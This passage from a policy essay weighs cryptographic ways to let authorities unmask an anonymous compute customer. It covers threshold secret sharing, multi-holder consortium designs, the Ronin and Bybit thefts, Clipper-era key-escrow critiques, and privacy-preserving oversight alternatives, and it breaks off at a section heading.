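These measures could probably keep out ordinary criminals on a modest budget. A determined intelligence service would be harder to keep out, since it needs to recruit or deceive only a few people and can easily find out who they are. Keeping a second copy of the key in another building gives thieves another place to try, but the custodian needs one because the names could never be recovered if a fire destroyed the only copy.

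## The case for splitting the key among several bodies

If one independent custodian holds the key, a spy who wants it has to get past only one small organization. If five organizations each hold a share of the key and any three can use it together, the spy has to get past three of them, and so does an official who wants to unmask a customer improperly. Splitting the key also makes the choice of custodian less contentious. The customer behind P-417 may distrust the courts, and the agency may distrust a privacy group, but both can accept a scheme in which neither body can use the key alone.

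Secret sharing avoids two problems with cutting the key in half. With two halves, each holder would already know half of the key, and if either lost its half, nobody could decrypt anything.

### Hiding a number in a straight line

In 1979, the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method for splitting a secret. It relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line. Whoever splits the secret picks a random line whose height at x = 0 is the secret, then gives each holder the line's height at a different value of x.

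The arithmetic runs modulo a prime number, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by that number. Take 11 as the prime, 5 as the secret and 3 as the randomly chosen slope:

f(x) = 5 + 3x (mod 11)

The share at x = 1 is 8. At x = 2 the formula gives 11, which leaves a remainder of 0, and at x = 3 it gives 14, which leaves 3. A court might receive the 8, a privacy group the 0 and a law firm the 3.

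Suppose the court and the law firm cooperate. Between x = 1 and x = 3 the line goes from 8 to 3, a change of −5, which is the same as 6 modulo 11. Two steps add 6, so the slope is 3. The secret is the line's value at x = 0, one step back from x = 1, which is 8 − 3 = 5.

The court learns nothing about the secret from its share, 8, alone. A secret of 0 would require a slope of 8, a secret of 1 would require a slope of 7, and so on up to a secret of 10, which would require a slope of 9. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and all eleven slopes were equally likely, so even a faster computer wouldn't help the court narrow them down.

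A real scheme uses a prime nearly 80 digits long. To require three holders instead of two, it uses a curve, f(x) = s + ax + bx², which takes three points to determine. Adding another term raises the requirement to four. A scheme can also have more holders than it requires. In a "three-of-five" scheme, five bodies hold shares and any three can recover the key.

### Decrypting without putting the key together

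If the holders met and combined their shares to decrypt the name behind P-417, the computer they used would then contain the whole private key, which can also decrypt the names behind P-416 and P-418. Anyone who copied the key could from then on decrypt names without the holders.

Threshold decryption avoids this. Each holder applies its share to the encrypted name on its own machine and sends out only the result. To illustrate, the shares from the previous example can be reused with encryption modulo 23, because the powers of 2 then repeat every eleven steps.

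The private key is 5, and the public key is 2⁵ = 32, or 9 modulo 23. The provider wants to encrypt a name that the number 3 represents. It picks a random number, say 4, and calculates two things:

2⁴ = 16 and 9⁴ = 6 (mod 23)

The 6 is a mask. The provider multiplies the name by it, getting 3 × 6 = 18, and attaches 16 and 18 to the report. The court raises 16 to the power of its share, and the law firm does the same:

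16⁸ = 12 and 16³ = 2 (mod 23)

They send 12 and 2 to the investigator, who combines them:

12⁷ × 2⁵ = 6 (mod 23)

The exponents 7 and 5 are public weights that depend only on which holders took part. The same weights would recover the secret from the shares themselves, since 7 × 8 + 5 × 3 = 71, which is 5 modulo 11. The investigator now has the mask, 6, and divides 18 by it to get the name, 3.

Nobody ever calculated the private key. The mask opens only this report, because the provider will pick a different random number for the next one. With numbers of realistic size, nobody knows a practical way to work back from the court's result, 12, to its share of the key. The holders also never see the name if they send their results only to the investigator.

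The key is still vulnerable when it is created, because an official who generates it and hands out the shares briefly holds all of it. The holders can avoid this by generating the key together. Each one picks a random secret, splits it among all the holders and adds up the pieces it receives. Each holder's total is its share of the key, and no one ever sees the whole key.

### A consortium that votes on each name

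*SELDOM* (Wagner, Matzutt and Henze, 2026) gives the fullest version of this idea for an anonymity network. Its system is a modified Tor, which passes a user's internet traffic through several relays so that websites can't tell where it came from. In SELDOM, the relays also store the user's internet address, encrypted so that only a consortium acting together can read it.

A law enforcement agency that sees suspicious traffic leaving the network sends the consortium a request about that one connection, with its reasons. If enough members vote to approve the request, they jointly decrypt the address and send the last set of partial results only to the agency, so the members don't learn whom they have unmasked.

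Wagner and colleagues want three groups in the consortium: judicial representatives of the participating governments, privacy advocates, and companies known for resisting government demands, such as Mozilla and Apple. They include companies because companies can withstand political pressure better than a typical privacy group can. For compute, that third group would be hard to fill, because a technology company strong enough to resist a government is quite likely to rent out chips, rent them from others, or compete with a company that does.

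They leave the consortium's size and voting rule open but recommend requiring more members to decrypt than to approve a request. For example, a consortium of nine might need five votes to approve a request and seven members to decrypt. Five conspirators could then win a vote but could not decrypt a name by themselves. The drawback is that after a five-to-four vote, two members who voted no must help decrypt, and any three who refuse can block the majority's decision.

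Seldom also gives a veto to the last relay in the chain, which is outside the consortium. The relay encrypts the link between the suspicious connection and the stored address, and removes that encryption only after receiving mathematical proof that the consortium recorded and approved the request. Even a dishonest consortium therefore can't trace a connection without leaving a record. In a compute scheme, GAO, Congress's auditor, could have this role if providers added an outer layer of encryption that only GAO could remove. GAO would then know about every unmasking. However, it would be one more body that could lose a key, and taking part in every unmasking would make it less of an outsider.

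The public learns immediately that an agency has made a request and whether the consortium approved it. After a fixed delay, Seldom publishes the reasons and each member's vote, but never the user's identity. The members can postpone publication only if they all agree, so a single honest member can block a postponement.

The immediate notice would need changing for compute, because it could warn the customer behind P-417 even more clearly than a monthly count of unmaskings would. Even the delayed publication could identify the customer if the stated reasons mentioned 10,000 chips and a start date of March 1. The scheme could publish votes after a year with the number of chips and the dates removed, but outsiders would then find it harder to judge whether the reasons were good.

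The cryptography is fast enough. Wagner and colleagues found that decryption with 75 members took 32.8 seconds of computation, with one processor core per member. This excludes network delays and assumes that members decide instantly, though the researchers expect decisions to take hours to days in practice. They ran the tests on a single server with nine relays and no real users, so the result is good evidence of how the mathematics performs but almost no evidence of how a consortium of governments and campaigners would behave.

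The system can't stop a large enough group of members from colluding with the last relay. Wagner and colleagues think this is unlikely because the members are publicly known and would face serious consequences if caught. Protection against such collusion therefore depends on the choice of members rather than on encryption.

### Law firms as share-holders

The blockchain Concordium already divides its key. Companies called identity providers check a user's passport or a business's papers and keep the record, but they don't know which accounts the user opens. Each account carries an encrypted identifier. Three "privacy guardians", typically law firms, hold shares of the key, and any two of them together can decrypt the identifier.

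An investigator who wants to know who owns an account takes the encrypted identifier and a court order to the guardians. Each guardian decrypts its part and sends back the result, and the investigating authority combines two results into the identifier. The identifier is not a name, and the guardians "hold keys, not data," according to Concordium's *Identity Without Surveillance by Design*. The authority therefore has to take the identifier to the identity provider, which looks up the matching record. If the provider is in another country, this step requires a further court order.

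Someone who stole two guardians' shares would therefore get only a list of meaningless identifiers, and would still have to break into the identity providers to identify anyone. For P-417, the provider could encrypt an internal customer number instead of a name. The agency would get the number from the share-holders and ask the provider for the name. A thief with the key could tell which reports belonged to the same customer, which is a real leak, but would not learn who the customer was.

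The disadvantage is that the provider regains its power to stall or to warn the customer. The provider also knows more than Concordium's identity providers do, because it keeps the record of the job alongside the name. The extra step therefore protects customers from thieves and officials but not from a careless provider.

The process can also start from a name. According to Concordium's *Identity disclosure processes*, an authority can give a suspect's name to the identity providers, which return any matching records. Each record contains an encrypted linking key. Two guardians decrypt the key, and the authority uses it to find all the suspect's accounts. This would suit the April 10 tip about P-417, which named a Chinese company. The agency could ask whether that company had rented any of the reported jobs, without decrypting the names behind the three or four other jobs that fit the tip.

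Concordium's *When the System Is Asked to Open* says that only a Swiss court order can start a disclosure, and presents Switzerland's strong privacy law as an advantage. The process document requires an order from the courts where each guardian is based. The two documents agree if all three guardians are in Switzerland, but then one country's courts have power over all of them.

Concordium explains the procedure through hypothetical investigations and reports no completed ones. Its design is a useful model for compute, but it provides no evidence yet about how quickly the law firms would respond or whether they would refuse a faulty order.

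### Giving each branch its own role

In both of those schemes, the share-holders are interchangeable. *Frontdoors, Not Backdoors* (Mishra, Chevalley and colleagues, 2026) gives them different roles. It deals with digital identity cards, such as the ones the European Union and Switzerland are preparing, which will let people prove things like being over 18 without saying who they are. An adult could abuse this by selling proofs of age to children online, and nobody could tell who had done it.

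One paper proposes that the user's phone attach an encrypted copy of the user's identity to every proof. Police, a judicial body and a non-governmental organization (NGO) that campaigns for digital privacy share the power to decrypt it. In an earlier version of the paper, *Towards Accountability for Anonymous Credentials* (Mishra and Burkhart, 2026), the police need probable cause and must persuade a judge to issue a warrant. The police, the judge and one or more NGOs then run the decryption together. In a prototype, attaching the encrypted identity added 13–16% to the computation needed for each proof.

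For P-417, the agency, a court and a privacy group would take these roles. The court's own computer would have to take part in the decryption, so a forged court order would be useless. The risk of hackers made a court a poor place for the whole key, but it matters less when the court holds only a share.

Mishra and colleagues say that if the police and the judges colluded, the privacy NGO could detect the misuse and block further use. That seems to allow a first improper unmasking before the NGO steps in. The arrangement also makes the NGO the last safeguard, and such groups often depend on donations. An NGO that ran out of money, or that objected to unmasking on principle, could halt the scheme.

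In *PAPR*, another design for anonymous credentials, each user's software splits the user's identity among a randomly selected committee of other users instead of prominent share-holders. The authority doesn't know who is on the committee, so it has to post its request on a public bulletin board and can't unmask anyone in secret. This suits a large population, but compute has only a few dozen very large customers, who compete with each other, and a public request would warn the suspect.

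### What splitting gains

Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of having its share stolen at some point while the key is in use. The figure is invented, and the calculation assumes the thefts are independent, so a break-in at one holder doesn't make a break-in at another more likely.

With one holder, the chance that a thief can decrypt names is 10%. With two-of-three, the thief needs exactly two shares, which can happen in three ways, or all three:

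3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

With three-of-five, the thief needs three, four or five shares:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.86%

Going from one holder to five therefore reduces the risk by a factor of almost twelve, provided the holders are about as good as the single custodian they replace. A well-funded custodian with a 2% risk is safer than three law firms at 10% each under a two-of-three rule. Several holders would also have to share limited funding. The levy suggested for a single custodian raised $2.9 million a year, which comes to $580,000 each for five holders, enough for perhaps two or three staff and some equipment.

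Independence matters even more. Add a 5% chance of a common-cause failure, meaning a single event that defeats all the holders at once, such as a flaw in software that they all use. The risk for three-of-five becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086 = 5.8%,

nearly seven times what it was. More holders hardly help. A four-of-seven scheme would bring the risk down only to 5.3%, and no number of holders could bring it below 5%. Halving the chance of the common failure would bring three-of-five down to 3.3%. Once a scheme has a few competent holders, its designers should worry less about finding another one and more about what the existing ones have in common.

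### Nine keys and one company

The theft from the Ronin bridge in March 2022 shows that the number of key-holders can be misleading. The bridge let players of the online game Axie Infinity move cryptocurrency between the game's blockchain, Ronin, and Ethereum. Nine computers called validators each had a signing key, and a withdrawal needed five signatures. If each key had had a 10% chance of being stolen, independent of the others, the chance of a thief getting at least five would have been about 0.09%.

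But Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, held four of the nine. *Back to Building*, the company's account of the theft, says that attackers tricked an employee and used that access to reach its validators. They got the fifth signature by using a permission from the Axie DAO, an organization of the game's users that ran another validator. The DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf during heavy traffic in November 2021. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission.

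The thieves took 173,600 ether, Ethereum's currency, and $25.5 million in a digital currency pegged to the dollar. The FBI attributed the theft to Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea. In practice, the five-of-nine rule was only as strong as one company's security.

Sky Mavis responded by adding validators, aiming for 21 within three months and eventually more than 100. More validators help only if other organizations run them. A compute statute should therefore set its threshold in organizations, not keys, and prohibit one holder from acting for another, even temporarily. Splitting the key makes temporary permission tempting when, for example, a holder's only trained employee is on vacation.

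Sky Mavis took six days to notice that the money was gone. A thief who decrypted customers' names could be harder to detect, because no money would be missing.

### Signers who saw the same false screen

Attackers took more than $1.4 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, without needing to steal the keys that its staff used to approve transfers. Bybit kept much of its money in a wallet that required at least three people to sign, each with their own key. The signers prepared and reviewed transfers through a website run by an outside company, Safe. According to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), the attackers broke into a Safe developer's computer and altered the website so that it misled only Bybit's signers. On February 21, 2025, the signers approved what looked like a routine transfer but gave the attackers control of the wallet.

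Each signer also had a separate device that could have shown something was wrong. But the details were hard to read, and the signers approved the transaction without checking them fully, as Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* describes. Each may have assumed that the others would notice a problem. Requiring several signers adds little protection if they all rely on the same screen.

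Holders of the compute key's shares could make the same mistake if the agency gave them all the same software for handling requests. An attacker who altered that software could show five holders a valid order for P-417 while sending their devices the encrypted name from P-418, and all five would believe they were following the law.

The judge's order should therefore contain a fingerprint (a hash) of the encrypted name. Before using its share, each holder's device would check the judge's signature and confirm that the encrypted name it received matched the fingerprint. The device would then refuse the wrong name even if the holder's screen showed false information. The holders would still need devices with internal software from different suppliers, since one flaw in a shared design would expose them all to the same attack.

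### Holders under one government

Key holders can also fail together if they are part of the same government. The two escrow agents for the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s, were both federal executive agencies, so they answered to the same president.

China has built a similar division into a new identity system for AI agents, programs that act on a person's behalf. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* and expected it to launch in the third quarter of 2026. Several of them work for organizations that run it. The Ministry of Public Security knows a person's real identity but not which agents the person uses. The State Information Center, another government body, knows which pseudonym each agent belongs to but not the person behind it. Businesses that deal with the agent see neither. To identify somebody, a legal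 authority has to compel both bodies.

This separation relies on administrative rules, with no shared key. He and his colleagues acknowledge that a state able to compel both bodies can identify anyone, and that threshold encryption has the same limit when every share-holder is in one jurisdiction. They argue that their version at least leaves a record in two separate agencies, whereas a purely cryptographic split may leave none. That is a fair objection to a badly designed threshold scheme, but a scheme in which every device keeps its own log would leave at least three records. In either case, a record is useful only if somebody outside the government can read it.

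The limit is less serious in a country where the branches of government check each other. An American court and GAO are both part of the US government, but the Secretary of Commerce can't give orders to either. They therefore count as two holders against an overreaching agency, though a new law ordering every American holder to cooperate would bind both.

### When a share goes missing

Requiring every holder to take part gives the best protection against theft and the worst against accidents. Suppose each of three holders has a 10% chance of losing its share, through a fire, a broken device or a forgotten password. If all three shares are necessary, the chance that nobody can decrypt anything is

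1 − 0.9³ = 27%.

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the professional body of the people who invent key-splitting schemes, held an online election for seven positions, as heise online's *WTF* reported. Three trustees each held a part of the decryption key, and the system needed all three parts to count the votes, but one trustee lost theirs. In a statement that Gutmann (2025) forwarded to a cryptography mailing list in *When your security is too secure*, the association called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and said that the result was technically impossible to obtain.

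The association annulled the election and reran it with a rule that any two of the three trustees could decrypt the results, according to the technology news site DIGIT. It had originally required all three so that two trustees could not collude to read individual votes. A reader of Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* asked whether the new rule made that possible. It does, so the association accepted a greater risk of collusion to reduce the risk of losing another election.

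The same trade-off appears if each share has a 10% chance of being stolen and a separate 10% chance of being lost.

| Rule | A thief can decrypt | The same, with a 5% common-cause failure | Too many shares are lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 10% | 14.5% | 10% |
| Two-of-three | 2.8% | 7.7% | 2.8% |
| Three-of-three | 0.1% | 5.1% | 27% |
| Three-of-five | 0.86% | 5.8% | 0.86% |

Three-of-five is the better choice under these assumptions. Three-of-three does better in the first column, but that advantage nearly disappears once a common failure is possible, and the risk of losing the key is about thirty times as high.

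Losing the key would do less damage to a compute scheme than to an election. The agency could still ask the provider for a customer's name, as long as the provider was in business and had kept the record, but it could no longer learn the name without the provider knowing. Compute regulators can therefore guard against theft somewhat more strictly than the cryptographers did in their second election, though probably not so strictly that every holder must take part in unmasking a customer.

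Spare holders also help when an investigator needs a name at night, because requiring more signatures causes delay only if there are no spare signers. If each holder has an 80% chance of answering within the hour, a single custodian meets that deadline 80% of the time. A scheme that needs all three of its holders meets it 51% of the time, one that needs any two of three 90%, and one that needs any three of five 94%.

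A holder that refuses to use its share has the same effect as one that has lost it. Under three-of-five, any three holders can block an unmasking, even one that a judge has ordered. Congress would have to decide whether to allow that. Holders that judge each case become a second court, with less experience than the first and no right of appeal from its decisions. In most cases it seems better for holders only to check the order, with a right to ask the judge to reconsider one that looks wrong.

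### Five holders for P-417

Suppose Congress chose three-of-five and wanted no holder from the executive branch, which contains the agency that wants the names. A reasonable first list of holders might look like this.

| Share-holder | Who could compel it | What it might share with other holders |
|---|---|---|
| An office of the federal courts | US courts, Congress | Contractors and software common in the federal government |
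| GAO | Congress | The same contractors and software |
| A digital rights group | US courts, Congress | A rented cloud for email and backups |
| A law firm | US courts, Congress | The same cloud, and perhaps clients who rent compute |
| A privacy regulator in an allied country | Its own government | The same model of security device |

Every holder on the list except the foreign regulator is subject to American law. Congress could order the other four to decrypt every name, and three would be enough. To prevent that, the scheme would have to place at least three shares abroad. But three foreign holders could then unmask American customers without American agreement, and could also refuse every American request. Congress would be unlikely to accept this. One or two foreign shares are more realistic. They would make it harder for a foreign spy or an American official to obtain enough shares,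 but Congress could still compel enough holders to decrypt.

Shared cloud providers are a less obvious problem. If the digital rights group and the law firm both keep backups with the same provider, someone who breaks into it may get two shares. If GAO's contractor uses it too, the thief may get three, enough to read every name. The provider itself might rent chips to the customer behind P-417. It would already know that customer, but with three shares and a copy of the reports it could also identify its competitors' customers. No holder should keep its share, or any backup of it, on rented servers.

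For everything else, no supplier should be able to reach more than two holders' shares, because three shares are enough to reveal the names. Five holders would then need security devices from at least three manufacturers, say two from one, two from another and one from a third. This limit also protects against breakdowns. If a faulty update destroyed every device from one manufacturer, at most two shares would be lost, and the other three holders could still decrypt the names. Relatively few companies make these devices, and many products use the same free software libraries for their calculations, so the holders would need to check who made each device and which libraries it uses, as well as its brand.

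The limit applies to people as well. A consultant who set up the devices for three holders would know how to get into all three devices. The law firm's partners also should not sit on the digital rights group's board.

In the P-417 investigation, the judge signs the order on April 17. The agency sends the order and the encrypted name to all five holders. At the courts' office, a clerk carries the request to a device with no network connection. The device checks the signature and the fingerprint, records the request and produces a partial result. GAO does the same an hour later. The law firm's device rejects the request because its software is out of date, and the digital rights group's lawyer wants to read the order first. The foreign regulator, five time zones ahead, has closed for the day. The agency has two results and needs three, so it waits for the lawyer. She finds the order in good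 form, her group provides the third result, and the investigator has the name by early evening.

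## The case for having no key at all

Every arrangement so far lets somebody read the name behind P-417, even if it takes a judge and three share-holders. Some cryptographers and civil liberties groups think nobody should have that power. They expect that somebody will eventually steal the key, an insider will misuse it, or a government will find new uses for it, and that safeguards only postpone this. If the chance of a theft is 2% a year, an invented figure, then over twenty years it is

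1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%,

and a customer whose name gets out can't make anyone forget it. Nobody can steal a key that doesn't exist, and no president can order an official to use it.

Supporters of this view developed it in disputes over private calls and messages, beginning with a device that the US government promoted in 1993.

### How the Clipper chip worked

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged in between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls. Matt Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recounts that the government feared criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed a replacement that would let the police decrypt calls, and the government persuaded AT&T to switch by agreeing to buy a large number of the new devices, at more than $1,000 each. The new devices contained the Clipper chip, announced in April 1993.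 The approach was called key escrow because third parties kept the means of decryption and would release it only under stated conditions.

Each chip had a serial number and its own secret "unit key". The government split every unit key into two shares, one held by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the other by a division of the Treasury. One share alone revealed nothing about the key. Recovering the key meant comparing the shares bit by bit and writing 1 where they differed and 0 where they matched, so 1011 and 0110 gave 1101.

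At the start of a call, the two phones agreed on a fresh session key to encrypt the conversation. Each chip also sent a 128-bit message called the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF:

32 bits (serial number) + 80 bits (session key, encrypted with the unit key) + 16 bits (checksum) = 128 bits

The chip encrypted the whole LEAF with another key that all the chips shared. Police with a wiretap would use that shared key to read the serial number, then take the number to both agencies and combine their two shares into the unit key. With the unit key they could decrypt the session key, which they could then use to decrypt the call. The unit key would also let them decrypt every other call from that phone.

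Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, looked for a way to use the chip's encryption without giving the police access. A receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid LEAF. But it didn't have the other phone's unit key, so it could check only the LEAF's 16-bit checksum, which had just 65,536 possible values. Blaze found that someone could try random LEAFs on their own chip until one passed, which took about that many attempts. The other phone would accept this fake LEAF, and the police would get nothing from it.

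The New York Times reported his finding on its front page in 1994. NIST (1994) replied that the system still met its basic objective of giving users very secure communications while allowing lawful wiretaps. That was true for users who didn't try to cheat, but the police were most worried about the ones who did.

### Why Clipper failed

Blaze argues that Clipper would have failed even without the checksum flaw he discovered, for technical, commercial and political reasons.

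Clipper's lasting technical problem was its growing database of unit keys, which would have attracted anyone who wanted to listen to other people's calls. Its commercial problem was that it needed a special chip when software could encrypt a call at almost no extra cost. Only AT&T ever made a full product with it. The political problem was trust. The government held the keys, the NSA had designed the cipher in secret, and foreign buyers had little reason to want a phone that Washington could tap. The government's main leverage was its control over exports of strong encryption. It gave up key escrow around 2000, when industry pressure and European Union resistance led it to relax those controls.

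The commercial problem would hardly affect a compute scheme. Encrypting one name costs almost nothing, and the law would require providers to do it, whereas Clipper was voluntary. The political problem would return if both custodians again belonged to the executive branch. Clipper provides little evidence about whether two custodians can keep a key safe, because so few people used it that the agencies were barely tested.

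Blaze's discovery has a close parallel in compute. The agency can't tell whether the encrypted text attached to P-417 contains the customer's name or "John Doe" without decrypting it. But an auditor could check without the private key by visiting the provider, asking for the name and the random number r, and encrypting the name again with r. If the result differs from the text in the report, the provider lied. The auditor would learn the names of the customers checked, so a small random sample each year would be better than a full review.

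### Two reports, eighteen years apart

As the government tried to revive key escrow under other names, eleven cryptographers and security engineers, including Blaze, wrote the classic case against it, *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997). They left aside whether governments ought to have access and examined what providing it safely would require. They argued that any such system must keep a very sensitive secret both safe and quickly available for years. It also opens a new path to the data that the user can't see or control, and it gathers many people's secrets in one place, which makes a break-in worth more effort.

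They also thought a recovery center would inevitably make mistakes and accept some forged requests at the pace required. For each request, it would have to confirm the officer's identity, check the court order, identify the right target and time period, recover the key, send it securely and log everything. US rules at the time demanded all this within two hours, at any time of day, and more than 17,000 American law enforcement agencies might send requests.

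*The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* argues that splitting the key is not enough. Splitting at least doubles the custodians' costs, and the police still end up with the whole key, which somebody could then steal. Threshold decryption largely answers the second objection because the holders never assemble the key. But the paper's harshest criticism applies directly to the simplest compute scheme. It describes a system in which everyone encrypts to a recovery center's single public key, so that one theft would expose everything, and calls it "among the worst possible designs from a robustness point of view". The second edition, published in 1998, a year after the first, described the main finding as "substantively unchallenged".

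All eleven authors returned with four others when British and American leaders renewed the demand. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Keys Under Doormats*, concluded that the danger had grown. They gave three main reasons:

- Messaging services had begun to delete each session key after use, so that a later theft would not expose old conversations. Guaranteed police access would mean keeping a way to recover them.
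- Hundreds of thousands of software developers would have to build and test the access, and more complex software has more flaws.
- Whoever held the keys would become a target for criminals and foreign governments.

People have turned access systems against their owners. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, an unknown party used the wiretapping feature in a Greek telephone switch to listen to about 100 senior officials, including the prime minister. Insiders at Telecom Italia appear to have enabled illegal taps on 6,000 people over a decade. These were wiretapping systems without escrowed keys, but they show that other people can misuse a feature built for the police.

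The authors considered jurisdiction perhaps the greatest obstacle. They asked who would hold the keys once a service crossed borders. A German company would not want the US government to hold them, and the United States and China were unlikely to agree on a single custodian.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the European Commission announced a "technology roadmap" to find ways for police to read encrypted data lawfully. More than 80 organizations, companies and security experts objected in the Global Encryption Coalition's *Joint Letter European Internal Security Strategy* (2025). With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient can read a message. EFF, an American digital rights group that signed the letter, says that no form of lawful access to such messages preserves security and privacy. In a separate letter, 39 organizations and 43 experts asked for scientific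 evidence to guide the roadmap and for a chance to take part, according to EDRi's *Technical experts call on Commissioner Virkkunen for a seat on the table* (2025).

The Commission's detailed plan followed in June 2025. Inside Privacy's *European Commission publishes its plan to enable more effective law enforcement access* reports that the plan did not announce a law to break encryption, and that an expert group was to complete the roadmap in the second quarter of 2026. Austria's national computer emergency team, CERT.at (2025), repeated a colleague's joke that the Commission was planning a round square.

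In a separate EU dispute over message scanning, the European Parliament sought in July 2026 to keep end-to-end encrypted chats out of the temporary scanning rules (Euronews, *EU Parliament excludes end-to-end chats from message-scanning regime*, 2026). Two weeks later the EU extended the rules until 2028.

Britain went further and secretly ordered Apple to keep the ability to read customers' iCloud accounts, although an optional feature stored the encryption keys only on customers' own devices. In February 2025 Apple withdrew the feature in Britain instead of building a way around it. Britain later limited its demand to British users, and Apple challenged that version too, according to Constantin's *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (2026).

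For almost two years, the UK government refused to confirm that it had served Apple with a secret encryption order. On November 19, 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears national security cases, confirmed that the order existed. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, reports that the tribunal has yet to decide whether the order is lawful and that a hearing is due in the first half of 2027. The government argues that a judge can already authorize a search of a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that elected governments and judges, not technology companies, should decide such matters. Opponents of unmasking can argue that the government's secrecy prevented the public from debating the order.

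### Messages and customer names

Apple could give up its access to customers' files because it didn't need to read them. The provider that rents out 10,000 chips can't give up the name behind P-417, because it needs the name for its contracts and bills.

| | Private messages, as forecast in 1997 | Compute customers |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets within reach | Hundreds of billions of session keys | About 1,000 names, at 200 reports a year kept for five years |
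| Who may ask | More than 17,000 US agencies, and foreign ones | One agency |
| Time to respond | Two hours, day or night | Usually days |
| What a thief learns | What people said and wrote | Who rented how much compute, and when |
| Another copy | Often none | The provider's contracts and billing files |

These differences weaken much of the case. In 2015 Abelson and colleagues said that the police wanted access too quickly for custodians to keep keys offline or split them among several holders, the usual safeguards for such valuable secrets. A compute scheme with a few dozen unmaskings a year can use both safeguards. Abelson and colleagues also accepted that companies already escrow the keys to employees' laptops, and that this works tolerably well in a reasonably well-regulated industry within one country. Large-scale compute rental within the United States could come close to meeting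 those conditions.

Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler (2019), in *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner*, call the technical argument against access a tautology: letting somebody else in makes a system less secure because somebody else can get in. They still oppose laws that require such access, but they designed a less dangerous form of it for locked phones. Courts, watchdogs and universities would approve each request, and the police would then have to find the owners of several randomly chosen phones and get their help. That would take too much work to repeat for thousands of people. With P-417, the provider already has access because it knows the name, so the useful question is how much danger a key would add to that already posed by the provider's files.

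A key would add some risk. Someone who stole the key and the reports could identify every provider's customers, whereas someone who broke into one provider's billing system could identify only that provider's. In their 1997 report, Abelson and colleagues also feared that a national agency would use its access to help its own country's companies. That warning may apply even more to compute than to messages, because a list of who is training large models would be ideal for this purpose. A French AI company renting American chips has good reason to worry about such misuse.

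The jurisdiction problem also remains. If P-417 ran in Malaysia for a British customer of an American provider, three governments might each want a key. Agreeing on a key for a few hundred jobs is easier than for the world's messages, but a customer would still have to trust the least careful of the three governments.

### Overseeing P-417 without the name

Destroying the private key would not by itself prevent unmasking, because the agency could still subpoena the provider for the customer's name. That would amount to leaving the key with the provider. Congress would also have to bar the agency from using a report to demand a name, while leaving ordinary criminal investigations alone.

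The most private option is to report only totals. Each month, a provider would tell the agency how many chip-hours it had rented out for large jobs. The agency could follow the growth of large-scale computing and notice an unusual jump, but it could not tell whether one customer or ten had caused it.

Totals can still expose a customer. Suppose a provider would report 20 million chip-hours for March without P-417's job and 27.44 million with it. A rival who knows the provider's other business is steady can divide the extra 7.44 million by the 744 hours in March and work out that the job used exactly 10,000 chips. Rounding to the nearest 10 million would prevent this calculation, but it would also hide smaller changes from the agency.

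Providers can also hide their own totals and reveal only the sum. Suppose three providers have totals of 27, 40 and 13 million. Each pair agrees on a secret number, which one adds to its total and the other subtracts. With secret numbers of 5, 9 and 2 million, they might report 34, 44 and 2 million. The sum is still 80 million, because the secret numbers cancel out. In practice, the secret numbers would be so large that the individual reports revealed nothing. But the agency would not know which provider to ask about a jump in the sum.

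A second option keeps the individual reports and has the provider prove that the customer is not on a sanctions list. The provider would use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It first commits to the customer's name with the hash h = H(name, r). If the agency publishes its list in alphabetical order, the name of a company that isn't on it falls between two neighboring entries. The provider proves that the name behind h falls between two neighbors without revealing which two. Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler mention related systems that use such proofs to let the public audit secret surveillance without exposing investigations, but nobody appears to have built one for compute customers.

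A shell company that appears on no list would pass, even if a sanctioned company owned it. The provider would also have to repeat the proof whenever the list changed.

The agency must not choose the list, either. Suppose only fifty companies could afford P-417. The agency could put twenty-five of them on a list and see whether the provider could complete the proof. That would reveal which half contained the customer, and six such tests would be enough to identify it. A secret list that changed from day to day would therefore work as an unmasking key, so the list should be public and the law should define who belongs on it.

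The third option is for the agency to send P-417 a message through the provider, explaining its concern and setting a deadline for a reply. An innocent startup could reply through a lawyer, or reveal itself by supplying its name and r, which the agency would check against h. The provider would have to give the customer r for this purpose.

Silence would be some evidence of guilt. Suppose four jobs fit the April 10 tip, one of them is the Chinese company's, 90% of innocent customers reply and 20% of guilty ones do (all invented figures). Before anyone replies, each job has a 25% chance of being the right one. For a job whose customer stays silent, the chance rises to

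(0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 73%.

A customer's failure to answer a message might justify pausing the job, but more than a quarter of the customers who didn't answer would be innocent. The message would also warn the guilty customer.

| Question about P-417 | Totals | Proof against a list | Asking the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is large-scale computing growing? | Yes | No | No |
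| Is the recorded customer under sanctions? | No | Yes, if it is on the list | Only if it answers truthfully |
| Does a hidden parent company control it? | No | No, unless the provider found the parent | Only if it admits this |
| What is it training? | No | No | Only if it explains |
| Does it have another job at a second provider? | No | No | Only if it says so |
| Whom should the government prosecute? | No | No | Only if it comes forward |

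Together, these methods would handle routine oversight and clear many innocent customers. They work least well against the customer the agency most wants to find, one who hides behind a shell company and doesn't answer.

### Stopping a job without naming the customer

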